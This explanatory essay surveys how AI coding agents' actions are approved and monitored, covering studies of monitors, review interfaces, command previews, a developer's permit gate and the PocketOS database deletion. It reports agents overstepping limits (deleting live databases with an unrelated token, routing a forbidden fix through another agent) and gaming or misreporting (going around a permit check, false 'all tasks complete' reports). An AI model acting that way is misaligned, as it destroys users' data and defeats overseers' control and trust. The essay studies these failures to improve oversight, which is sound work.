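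Without the restriction in the user's own words to compare against, the monitor caught 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and its false alarms tripled. It also needs a complete record of what the agent did. With only part of the record, it caught 63.8% of these violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of sound jobs completed to 76.7%. A company whose agents work through many outside services will probably have only a partial record.

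When the monitor blocked actions on its own, it let through 7 of its 120 harmful test cases (6%), while people who read correct statements approved 24% of theirs. The cases differed, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the Claude Code results. Hossain and colleagues would let the monitor block what it can decide and send people the cases it can't, with a note of what evidence is missing.

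### Faster, and more confident when wrong

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier set of experiments that show how a clearer screen can mislead. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, and believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, although the cart held only two.

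The researchers then designed a new interface. It listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Each item linked to the relevant screenshots. Twelve people each judged eight finished answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

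Participants who missed an error were also more confident in their mistaken judgement with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. Because there were so few participants, the interval for this effect only just excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand according to the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a tick. An approver who sees a column of ticks has little reason to open the screenshots. In an earlier round with other designs, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants in that round caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements, though the tasks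 differed between the two.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the rearranged screen than with the log. The statements on that screen came from a recorder and were true. Nobody has yet tested the screen with false statements, and Hossain and colleagues say such a study is needed next. A confidently worded false sentence directly above the "approve" button could easily have the same effect as the green ticks.

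### Running the command first

A record of the past doesn't show what a command will do. Wu and colleagues, whose automated check tries out each command in an isolated workspace, give the example of "make clean && make", a standard way to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What the command deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. It removes the build folder in one workspace but the source code and its entire history in another.

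The system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command and condenses the results into a short report of changed files, attempted network connections and any passwords or keys the command read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results of that run, so nothing can change between the preview and the real action. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. The median decision takes 3.2 seconds.

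Wu and colleagues paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command. A check given the whole conversation but not the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. Having a model predict the effects from the code prevented about as much harm as observing them (3.9% of dangerous tasks ended badly with prediction and 7.8% with observation). But the check still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because the predictions left uncertainty about the effects. The main advantage of observing effects over predicting them was that the check blocked far fewer harmless tasks.

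One case is a database migration, a scripted change to a database. The agent's command made the change the user asked for but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode let it run. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the check blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests don't show how well people would use such reports. A tool can also detect that it is in a test environment, or behave differently the next time it runs. A preview would not have helped with the invoices, because a trial run of that email would show a file going to a permitted auditor, as the prompt did. An approver needs the history to judge the invoice file and a preview to judge the migration.

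### An evidence sheet for the database change

Database teams already preview changes in a similar way. *Database testing*, a design document from the software tools company GitLab, describes running a change in full on a short-lived copy of production data. According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, a bot then posts the duration, the change in database size, every query and the number of rows each query altered. Nobody can merge the change until the test run succeeds. *BranchBench* (2026) describes agents that create their own copies, for instance before adding a column to a customer table.

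A sheet for the agent's request to delete the old telephone column could look like this. The figures are invented but consistent with the 41,000 telephone numbers in the earlier example.

| Item | What the approver sees | Where it comes from | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Delete column old_phone from table customers, live database | The service that will run the command | Seconds |
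| Original instruction | "Remove phone columns we no longer need. Keep every customer's number." | The user's request, word for word | Seconds |
| Observed effect on a copy | 41,000 customers left with no number | A fixed query, run before and after the deletion | Seconds, if the database team has checked the query |
| Tests | 611 passed, 1 failed: appointment reminders | The build server, on the same version of the code | Seconds for the result, longer to judge what the tests cover |
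| Way to undo it | Column saved separately; trial restore took 4 minutes and recovered every number | The log of the trial restore | Seconds, if the trial took place |

An approver can refuse this proposal after reading three rows, because the instruction is to keep every customer's number and the deletion would lose 41,000 of them.

The third row takes the most preparation. A general-purpose preview might well miss the problem, because PostgreSQL, the database system GitLab uses, deletes a column by hiding it. A preview that reported duration, size and altered rows would show an almost instant change with no effect on size or rows. Someone has to decide beforehand that every proposed deletion needs a count of what would be lost. The agent can still help by claiming that the new column replaces the old one, since that claim identifies the two columns to compare in the query.

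The tests must come from somewhere other than the agent. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each of which built a software feature in stages, and checked every stage with hidden tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the new feature passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so an approver would learn almost nothing from a pass on the agent's own tests. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. Failing tests didn't help much either. Agents dismissed 321 of 367 final failures as unrelated or as older problems, but they had run the same test on the original code to check in only 23 of those cases. In the example, an agent might well dismiss the failed reminder test in the same way.

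The last row is of little use without a trial. GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines* require reviewers to look at the output of both making a change and rolling it back. For a deleted column, they would also need to check the contents, because a rollback can restore the column but leave it empty. *Deploy requests*, from the documentation of the database host PlanetScale, describes a stronger form of undo that lets a customer reverse a change for up to 30 minutes and keep the data written in the meantime. This option is unavailable if somebody chooses "instant" deployment, which most column deletions allow. The reversal can also fail if the deleted column was compulsory and had no default value, and new customers have signed up since the deletion. The 30 minutes may also run out before anyone notices a problem, for example if the first sign is a batch of reminders that fails overnight.

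The table has no row for the agent's own summary of its work. For this proposal, the summary might read: "The old phone column is redundant. I checked that all tests pass, and the change is safe to deploy." It is quicker to read than any row in the table, but an approver can't verify any of it without those rows. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated how well the work had succeeded.

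Errors in these summaries are hard to spot because much of the other content is true. One agent had to ensure that certain database tables always had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code stopped early for some tables and never added the missing indexes. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version. Every row of the sheet should therefore name the version of the change it describes, so that nobody can use an old result to support a new proposal.

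Yang, He and colleagues also built an automated detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. A company could use it to mark doubtful sentences in a summary, but it would miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. It is safer to leave the summary off the first screen, or to label it as the agent's claim and put it below the evidence.

With the sheet in front of them, the approver sends the proposal back with the note "Copy the 41,000 numbers first." The agent revises the proposal to fill in the new column, change the reminder program to read from it and then delete the old column. The database team's query runs again on a fresh copy and finds no customers without a number. The reminder test passes, and the approver can approve the new version in less than a minute.

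## Two software teams facing a flood of AI-written changes

A database change like this one usually also goes through code review, the approval step most software teams had before AI agents arrived. A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits a proposed change, called a pull request. Colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, and accept it or ask for revisions. Someone then merges it, which means adding it to the shared code.

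The proposal is exact because the reviewer sees every line the change adds or removes. The evidence is mostly a written description and automated test results. The service that hosts the code can act as the enforcement point by refusing to merge a change until a reviewer has accepted it and certain tests have passed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code. Reviewers need that knowledge to judge later changes.

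### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its developers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The company set no limit on how much they could use AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which does not name the company, studied its records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

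The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI's share of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09.

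Across the whole company, the number of changes rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an automated reviewer examined 84%, up from 19%. People wrote review comments on 21% of all changes, down from 39%.

Those percentages hide how much the total grew. The next table converts them into approximate numbers, starting from 100 changes before the target.

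| What human reviewers did | Before, of 100 changes | April 2026, of 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but approvals without comments nearly tripled, and nine times as many changes went through without a human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each reviewer could apparently do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reading.

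Even without commenting, a reviewer may have read a good change closely and had nothing to add, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the small points. Still, developers at another company, a large multinational, describe the same pressure. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 of them and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said of rushed colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of those who could compare, 47% said they now review less thoroughly than they want to more often than before, and 19% said they do so less often.

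The company gained speed by sending fewer changes through careful review and, late in the period, by starting to let automated review approve some changes. As changes piled up during 2025, the slowest tenth came to take more than about 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge, but that figure fell in early 2026. Careful review had not become any faster. For changes on which a person commented, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

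Automated review has not clearly eased reviewers' workload either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI to review did not find it easier to keep up, although 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. Developers with the longest review queues may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

Public open-source projects may be moving in the other direction. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who gave the agent its task. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Review of agents' work looks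 stronger than review of people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but weaker if they count as the author, as they would under separation of duties.

### What steady revert rates can show

The company's simplest measures of quality barely moved. The share of changes that undo an earlier one, called reverts, fell slightly. Developers also did not seem to spend unusual effort repairing AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, they opened a bug fix in the same part of the code 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they were busier in general and also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often.

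He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if reviewers had let through many more changes that broke the product immediately, somebody would have had to undo them.

The figures are much less informative about slower harm. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, so the figures leave out security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. They also leave out faults that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, AI use had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all changes by 1.8. The records do not show whether those bugs were old or new.

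If the share of changes that need undoing stays at one in a hundred while the company merges three times as many changes, its customers encounter three times as many faults of that kind.

Even with perfect records of reverts, the company could not tell how good its reviewers are. The automated reviewers may now catch what people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so that reviewing less would add few reverts. The company could find out which explanation is right by planting test cases.

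### A permit for every change

Claude writes much of the code for Zabriskie, Christopher Meiklejohn's app for sharing and discussing live music. For months, Meiklejohn watched agents read a rule in their instructions, acknowledge it and then break it. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes the required approval step he built in response, which he called the permit gate.

Each proposed change had to include a permit, a small file listing which parts of the code the change could touch, its level of risk, and the tests the author offered as evidence. Changes above the lowest risk level also needed a proof file. A script created this file by running the tests and recording their output with a fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes whenever any of the files change. An automated job then checked the change against its permit and blocked the merge if the permit was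 missing, the change touched files the permit didn't list, or a required proof was out of date or contained a failed test.

Over about three weeks, agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times, even though the process resembled good practice in several ways. The permit described the proposal precisely, and the fingerprint tied the evidence to one version.

Many of the repairs had little chance of working. Some added more sentences to the agents' instructions. One was a check on the programmer's computer that had to be installed first, and the agents did not install it. That check also examined the files on the computer instead of the version the agent was submitting, so a permit could pass there and fail later. Another repair regenerated the proof at every submission and then rejected the submission because the proof file had just changed, so nobody could submit anything. Claude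 wrote most of these repairs and Meiklejohn approved them. He admits he read them as if a sentence in a file could constrain an agent.

#### A blank page with correct papers

One evening in April 2026, while users were following a concert by the band Goose, every page of the app went blank. An agent had added a heart animation for favourite comments to a component that wraps nearly every page. The new code ran some extra steps only after a page had finished loading. React, the software library that draws the app's pages, requires a component to run the same such steps every time it is drawn, so React crashed.

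The change had a correct permit and a proof file that pointed to passing tests. The tests had passed because they checked the page while it was still loading, when the loading symbol was in its expected place.

The quickest repair was to return to an earlier version. Submitting that as an ordinary change would have required its own permit and a full run of the tests, and Meiklejohn did not have ten minutes to spare in the middle of a concert. Instead, he used his own access to Railway, the hosting service, to roll back three releases directly. He could do this because the permit gate controlled what entered the shared code but not what ran on the servers. Only enforcement at deployment can close that gap.

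The rule had obstructed the repair because it required the same check for returning to a known version as for new, untested code. An earlier version may have its own problems, for example if the database has changed since, but the team has at least seen it run. A shorter check for rollbacks would have been reasonable.

Meiklejohn later corrected the animation and added a test that fails whenever the browser reports an unhandled error.

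#### Why he removed it

In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that a week after the outage, the paperwork was in order and the permit gate worked as he had designed it. He then looked at the last hundred automated runs, covering roughly a week, and found that the gate had blocked four. The ordinary test jobs had failed on the same four changes for the same reasons, and the rules about listed files and risk levels had blocked nothing.

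A hundred runs is a small sample. If the gate alone caught a bad change in one run out of fifty on average, it would have a 13% chance of catching none in a hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). But more runs might not have shown the rule about listed files to be useful, because the agent wrote both the change and the list, and the two would normally agree even if the change was a bad idea.

Meanwhile, the script took up more time as the pace of work increased. Whenever Meiklejohn brought newly merged code into an unfinished change, the fingerprint no longer matched and the script had to run all the tests again. The browser tests alone took several minutes. In a busy week, one change could need five or six of these reruns, and the ordinary jobs then repeated the same tests.

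Tying the proof to an exact version was sensible, since a change that worked yesterday may fail when combined with today's code. The waste came from running everything twice. If the gate had used the results of the ordinary test jobs, it could still have required proof for the exact version with almost no extra work, although it would not have caught more faults than it did.

Meiklejohn deleted the gate but kept the old permits as a record of how the agents had behaved. He still thinks that an agent should declare the scope and risk of its changes and the evidence for them. He now judges any such check by whether it catches failures that other checks miss, and whether the failures it prevents over the life of the project outweigh the effort of passing it.

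### Evidence about the form and evidence about the risk

The permit showed that an agent had completed a form. Meiklejohn needed to know whether the page would work. One way to tell these two kinds of evidence apart is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the change were harmful. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the change is harmful ÷ chance of it if the change is sound)

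Suppose that one change in twenty would blank the page (the figures here are invented). An agent is as likely to file a correct permit for a broken change as for a working one, so the fraction in brackets is 1, and the chance of a blank page is still one in twenty after the approver reads the permit. Now suppose a browser test passes every working change but only one in five of the broken ones. The fraction is then 0.2, the odds that a passing change is broken fall from 1:19 to 1:95, and about one passing change in 96 is broken.

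| Evidence | What it establishes | Would it look different if the page crashed? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit with the right file list | The agent filled in the form and changed only those files | No |
| Up-to-date proof of passing tests | The chosen tests pass on this version | Only if one of them waits for the page to load |
| Approval without a comment | A colleague accepted the change | Only if the colleague ran the code or saw the fault |
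| Browser test of the loaded page | The page appears without an error | Yes |

Evidence that is strong for one risk can be useless for another. A browser test would reveal a crash, but not that the animation sends users' messages to a stranger. Someone therefore has to name the failures that matter before choosing the evidence. For an app whose users meet on its pages, a blank page is one of the most important.

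Forms are still useful in the audit log, where a permit can show what the agent said it would do, but they cause trouble when a team counts them as protection. Extra review can run into the same problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers' favourite remedy was for authors to review their own changes before asking others to. That could save reviewers a lot of time, but if authors only have to tick a box to confirm they have done it, the box is another permit that records only what they said.

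### Approval by outside boards

Large organisations faced this problem before AI. Many required a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team, to approve each change before release. DORA (2019), a research programme now at Google that surveys software professionals, recommended replacing these heavyweight approvals by having colleagues review changes during development, supported by automated tests.

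DORA's researchers found that outside approval slowed delivery, and they found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Their data supported the explanation that slow approval could make matters worse by leading teams to release larger batches less often, so that more can go wrong in each release. Reviewers who don't work closely with the code may also not understand what a change will do.

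The finding is a correlation from a survey. Companies with fragile or heavily regulated systems may be the most likely to have boards, and this could hide some of the boards' benefit. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But DORA's measures of performance include speed, so a slow approval step lowers the score even if it prevents accidents.

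Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined about a million technology changes at financial firms. In a passage quoted on the engineering site sysdesign-wiki, it reported that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms they rejected none in 2019. As with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. But if a board would approve anything, its approval has the same value as the permit in the calculation above.

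DORA's advice fits both of the newer cases. DORA warns against sending every change through the same process, and against responding to each failure by adding more process, which Meiklejohn did for three weeks. It also recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency. Its researchers still want separation of duties, which is barely possible on a project with one developer.

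Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises DORA's later research on AI, which found that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often reduces stability. By contrast, revert rates held steady at the company He and colleagues studied. The two findings may both be right, since reverts capture only part of what makes software unstable, and that company had unusually good conditions for adopting AI. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concluded that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

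### How AI laboratories approve their own code

The companies that make coding agents have the same shortage of reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. OpenAI runs automated review on all its internal changes. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as one of the new risks.

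One OpenAI team went further and stopped requiring human approval. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product for which agents wrote every line. Three engineers, later seven, oversaw about 1,500 merged changes in five months. People may review a change but don't have to, agents often merge their own work, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

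The argument depends on whether mistakes are easy to correct. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. A blank page would inconvenience colleagues for an hour, but no later change can undo a leak of customer data.

The team also collected better evidence than Meiklejohn's setup allows. Its agents can start a separate copy of the app for each change, operate it through a browser, and record one video of the fault and another of the repaired version. A video of the loaded page would have shown that the heart animation was broken. But the agent decides what to film, so it may miss a fault it did not think of. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, but have since given much of that work to agents. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well the program's structure will hold up over years.

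Anthropic moved in the same direction during 2026. It launched an automated reviewer for customers on 9 March (Ticong, 2026) and said the tool "won't approve PRs" because that remained a human decision. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own changes with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong, though they may have ignored others without confirming them. In one case, the tool warned that a routine-looking one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

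By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (Nolan, 2026). In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, an article from around that summer, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, explains that the company now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. It sorts code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes. Clinton also writes that engineers own the final approval. For code that Claude merges, this seems to mean that they are responsible for the result, because people read only a sample of those approvals, with more attention to the riskier ones.

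Sampling is better at finding a repeated mistake than a single one. If people check a random 5% of automated approvals, the chance that they see at least one of *n* similar mistakes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 5% for one mistake, 51% for fourteen and 90% for 45. These figures are illustrative because Clinton does not give the sampling rate. They also assume the person recognises the mistake when they see it.

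Anthropic tests new automated reviewers before relying on them. At first they can only post comments for a person to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. These attempts provide direct evidence about the risk, but Clinton does not report how many of the changes the reviewers catch. He says the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is a real improvement, since all of those bugs had reached users, but the other two-thirds would presumably still have got through.

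Clinton also describes a case in which human approval did stop an agent. Anthropic uses the agent to investigate faults in its live services. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it doesn't have permission to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another copy of Claude that could write code and asked it over Slack to push the fix. Human review caught the attempt, and Clinton concluded that companies should limit what agents can access and do, including through other agents, instead of relying on instructions to the model.

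## The PocketOS database deletion: approval as a written instruction

In April 2026, an agent deleted a live database belonging to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Unlike Anthropic's fault-finding agent, this agent needed no help from another agent.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the day after it happened. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of its software. The agent ran into a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that programs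 use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, and nobody had asked. PocketOS therefore had a kind of approval step, but relied on the agent alone to enforce it.

### What PocketOS got back, and when

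Two news reports describe the damage differently, but both are right because they cover different days. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports a recovery "apparently in full".

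On Saturday 25 April, the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people arrived to collect cars the system had no record of. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. In a post dated 27 April, he wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Railway's Abdelwahab confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data.

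The two sides also differ on the backups. According to Railway's own documentation, which Crane quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the request only made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of everyone's data at another site. Either way, PocketOS had no recent copy it could use that weekend.

### The written rules

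When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though many headlines called it a confession. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that a language model generates such text from its training data and the conversation so far, and may apologise to please the user.

One rule in that list was an order, in capitals, never to guess. Another forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the most specific rule did not literally cover what the agent did. A sensible reader would extend it to databases. But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to the test version. If it did assume that, even a perfectly worded rule against deleting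 live data might have failed, because the agent did not think the data was live.

Written rules take a few minutes to draft, add no delay afterwards and probably prevent many accidents. But they can't guarantee that an agent will follow them, which is why Crane called them "advisory, not enforcing".

PocketOS could have set Cursor to ask for approval before every command. The prompt would have shown a long web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a volume ID made of random characters, with nothing to indicate that a live database was involved. Someone might well have refused it, since the task did not call for deleting anything, but most of Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands. This setting also requires people to approve every routine command.

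Limiting the agent to a few approved internet addresses would have been more reliable. If Railway had not been among them, the request would have failed. But the agent could not have managed anything else on Railway either, and someone would have had to extend the list whenever a task needed a new address.

### The token

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, but it could also delete any volume in the account. He says Railway gave no warning of this and no way to restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab disputes the second point. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and even for one environment within a project, such as staging. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious.

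The narrower tokens Railway offered, which worked in only one environment, might not have prevented the deletion. A token restricted to staging should have been unable to affect live data, but PocketOS needed this token to manage web addresses, and the addresses customers visit normally belong to the live environment. A token restricted to the live environment could have managed those addresses and still deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed to limit which actions the token allowed, and Railway offered such detailed permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

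A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Such a token takes a few minutes to set up and delays work only when a job needs a permission the token lacks.

Where PocketOS kept the token also mattered. An agent can use any password or token in any file it can read, so restricting the agent's own account does little if a more powerful token is stored in another folder it can read. Railway's newer connection for AI tools avoids this by having the user log in through a browser and choose which projects the tool may reach. These tokens expire quickly, and the user doesn't have to store them in a file. But people have to log in again from time to time, and unattended overnight jobs still need a stored token, preferably on a computer the agent can't use.

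### The request

Railway's customers could delete a volume in two ways. On the website, Railway checked that the user was an administrator, asked for a second proof of identity if the user had set one up, and waited 48 hours before destroying the data. When the request came through the API, the interface that programs use, Railway destroyed the data at once. The protection covered only one of the two routes, which is a failure of complete mediation.

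Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same API request to delete the wrong one of two volumes. An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The customer described the deletion as their own mistake, so the safeguard was worth adding to the API even without AI agents.

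A piece of Railway's code shows how easily such a gap can arise. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, includes a function that delays a deletion only if the calling program requests a delay and names both a user and a change record. If any of these is missing, the function deletes immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusal by default would make the delay the default, so a programmer who forgot to ask for it would leave some unwanted data in storage for two days.

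Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. Several people on Hacker News, a programming forum, objected that an agent in this state would answer "yes" to any prompt from the API. The table compares Crane's suggestions and some from the forum with the delay.

| Protection at the hosting service | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Cost on an ordinary day |
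|---|---|---|
| Typing the volume's name | Probably not, since the agent could include the name in its request | Seconds |
| A first request that lists what would disappear and returns a one-time code, and a second that must include the code | Only if the list made the agent reconsider | One more request |
| A lock on important volumes | Yes, if the token could not release the lock | An extra step to delete a locked volume |
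| Approval by text message or email | Yes, if the person refused and the agent could not read the messages | A wait for every deletion |
| A 48-hour delay | No, but PocketOS could have undone it | Two more days of storage |

The one-time code approves only one exact deletion, which protects people who read the list. It does little to stop an agent that is determined to finish, because the agent can use the same token to request the code and then submit it.

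Crane argued in the discussion that every destructive action should need a person's approval. Another participant answered that programs could then no longer delete their own temporary data unattended. A company that creates a temporary copy of its database for each proposed change may delete dozens of copies a day, and would not want a text message about each one. A lock on the live volume would protect the important data while still letting programs delete the copies.

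### Why the agent's computer was the wrong place for the check

Anyone who held PocketOS's token could send the deletion request from any program on any computer. A check in Cursor covers only the commands that pass through Cursor, so it would not cover a script that the agent wrote and a colleague later ran, or a request that somebody typed by hand.

All of these routes end at Railway's servers, which deleted the volume after checking that the token was valid and had permission to delete it. Making approval compulsory therefore required changing either what the token permitted or what the servers did with a permitted request, and instructions to the agent changed neither.

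A similar deletion happened in July 2025 at Replit, which provides both an AI coding agent and the hosting for what it builds. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, said the agent had deleted a live database during a coding experiment, and that Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable". Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but this too was an instruction that only the agent enforced. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, a fix it could make itself because it ran both the agent and the database, whereas Crane had to rely on Cursor for the agent and on Railway for the servers.

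### The backups

A usable backup would have reduced the missing bookings from three months to a day or less, though it would not have prevented the deletion. Railway's *Backups* describes scheduled daily, weekly and monthly backups, with the daily ones kept for six days. More frequent backups would not have helped, because PocketOS lost access to all of its backups when the volume was deleted.

PocketOS needed a nightly copy of its database stored with another company, under a password that neither the agent nor the Railway token could access. For a small business, this means a modest storage bill, perhaps a day's work to set up, and an occasional trial restore. It doesn't slow down individual changes.

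### When a delay can replace approval

After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website. When somebody deletes a volume, Railway emails the administrators. If someone cancels the deletion within the 48 hours, Railway restores the volume. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

Unlike an unanswered proposal, a delayed deletion goes ahead if nobody reacts. In exchange, people spend time only on the deletions that were wrong. Suppose a company deletes 100 volumes a month and one of these deletions is a mistake. At two minutes each, approval takes 200 minutes, not counting the waiting, and the approver may still miss the mistake. With a delay, nobody has to do anything about the other 99. If storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a 100-gigabyte volume for two more days costs one dollar. (These figures are invented.)

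The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane would have, since he was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But an archive that the accountants open once a year could be gone for months before anyone missed it, so approval in advance is safer for that kind of data. It also helps to take the data out of use immediately, because nobody has a reason to cancel a deletion that has no visible effect for 48 hours. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, and a business that closes at weekends would have had to rely on an administrator reading email.

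The agent also must not be able to end the delay early. The process in Abdelwahab's earlier post accepts a signal that cancels or overrides the wait, so the protection depends on who may send that signal. Some data has to be deleted quickly, for example when a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

Railway's delay applies to deleting a volume, but not to deleting data inside it. In a forum thread from May, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026) described losing a business's bookings, customer records and financial data to a single database command. The customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The customer was told that the volume was intact, the command was valid, and Railway could not reverse it without backups that the customer had set up. The delay would not cover deleting the old telephone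 column in the earlier example either.

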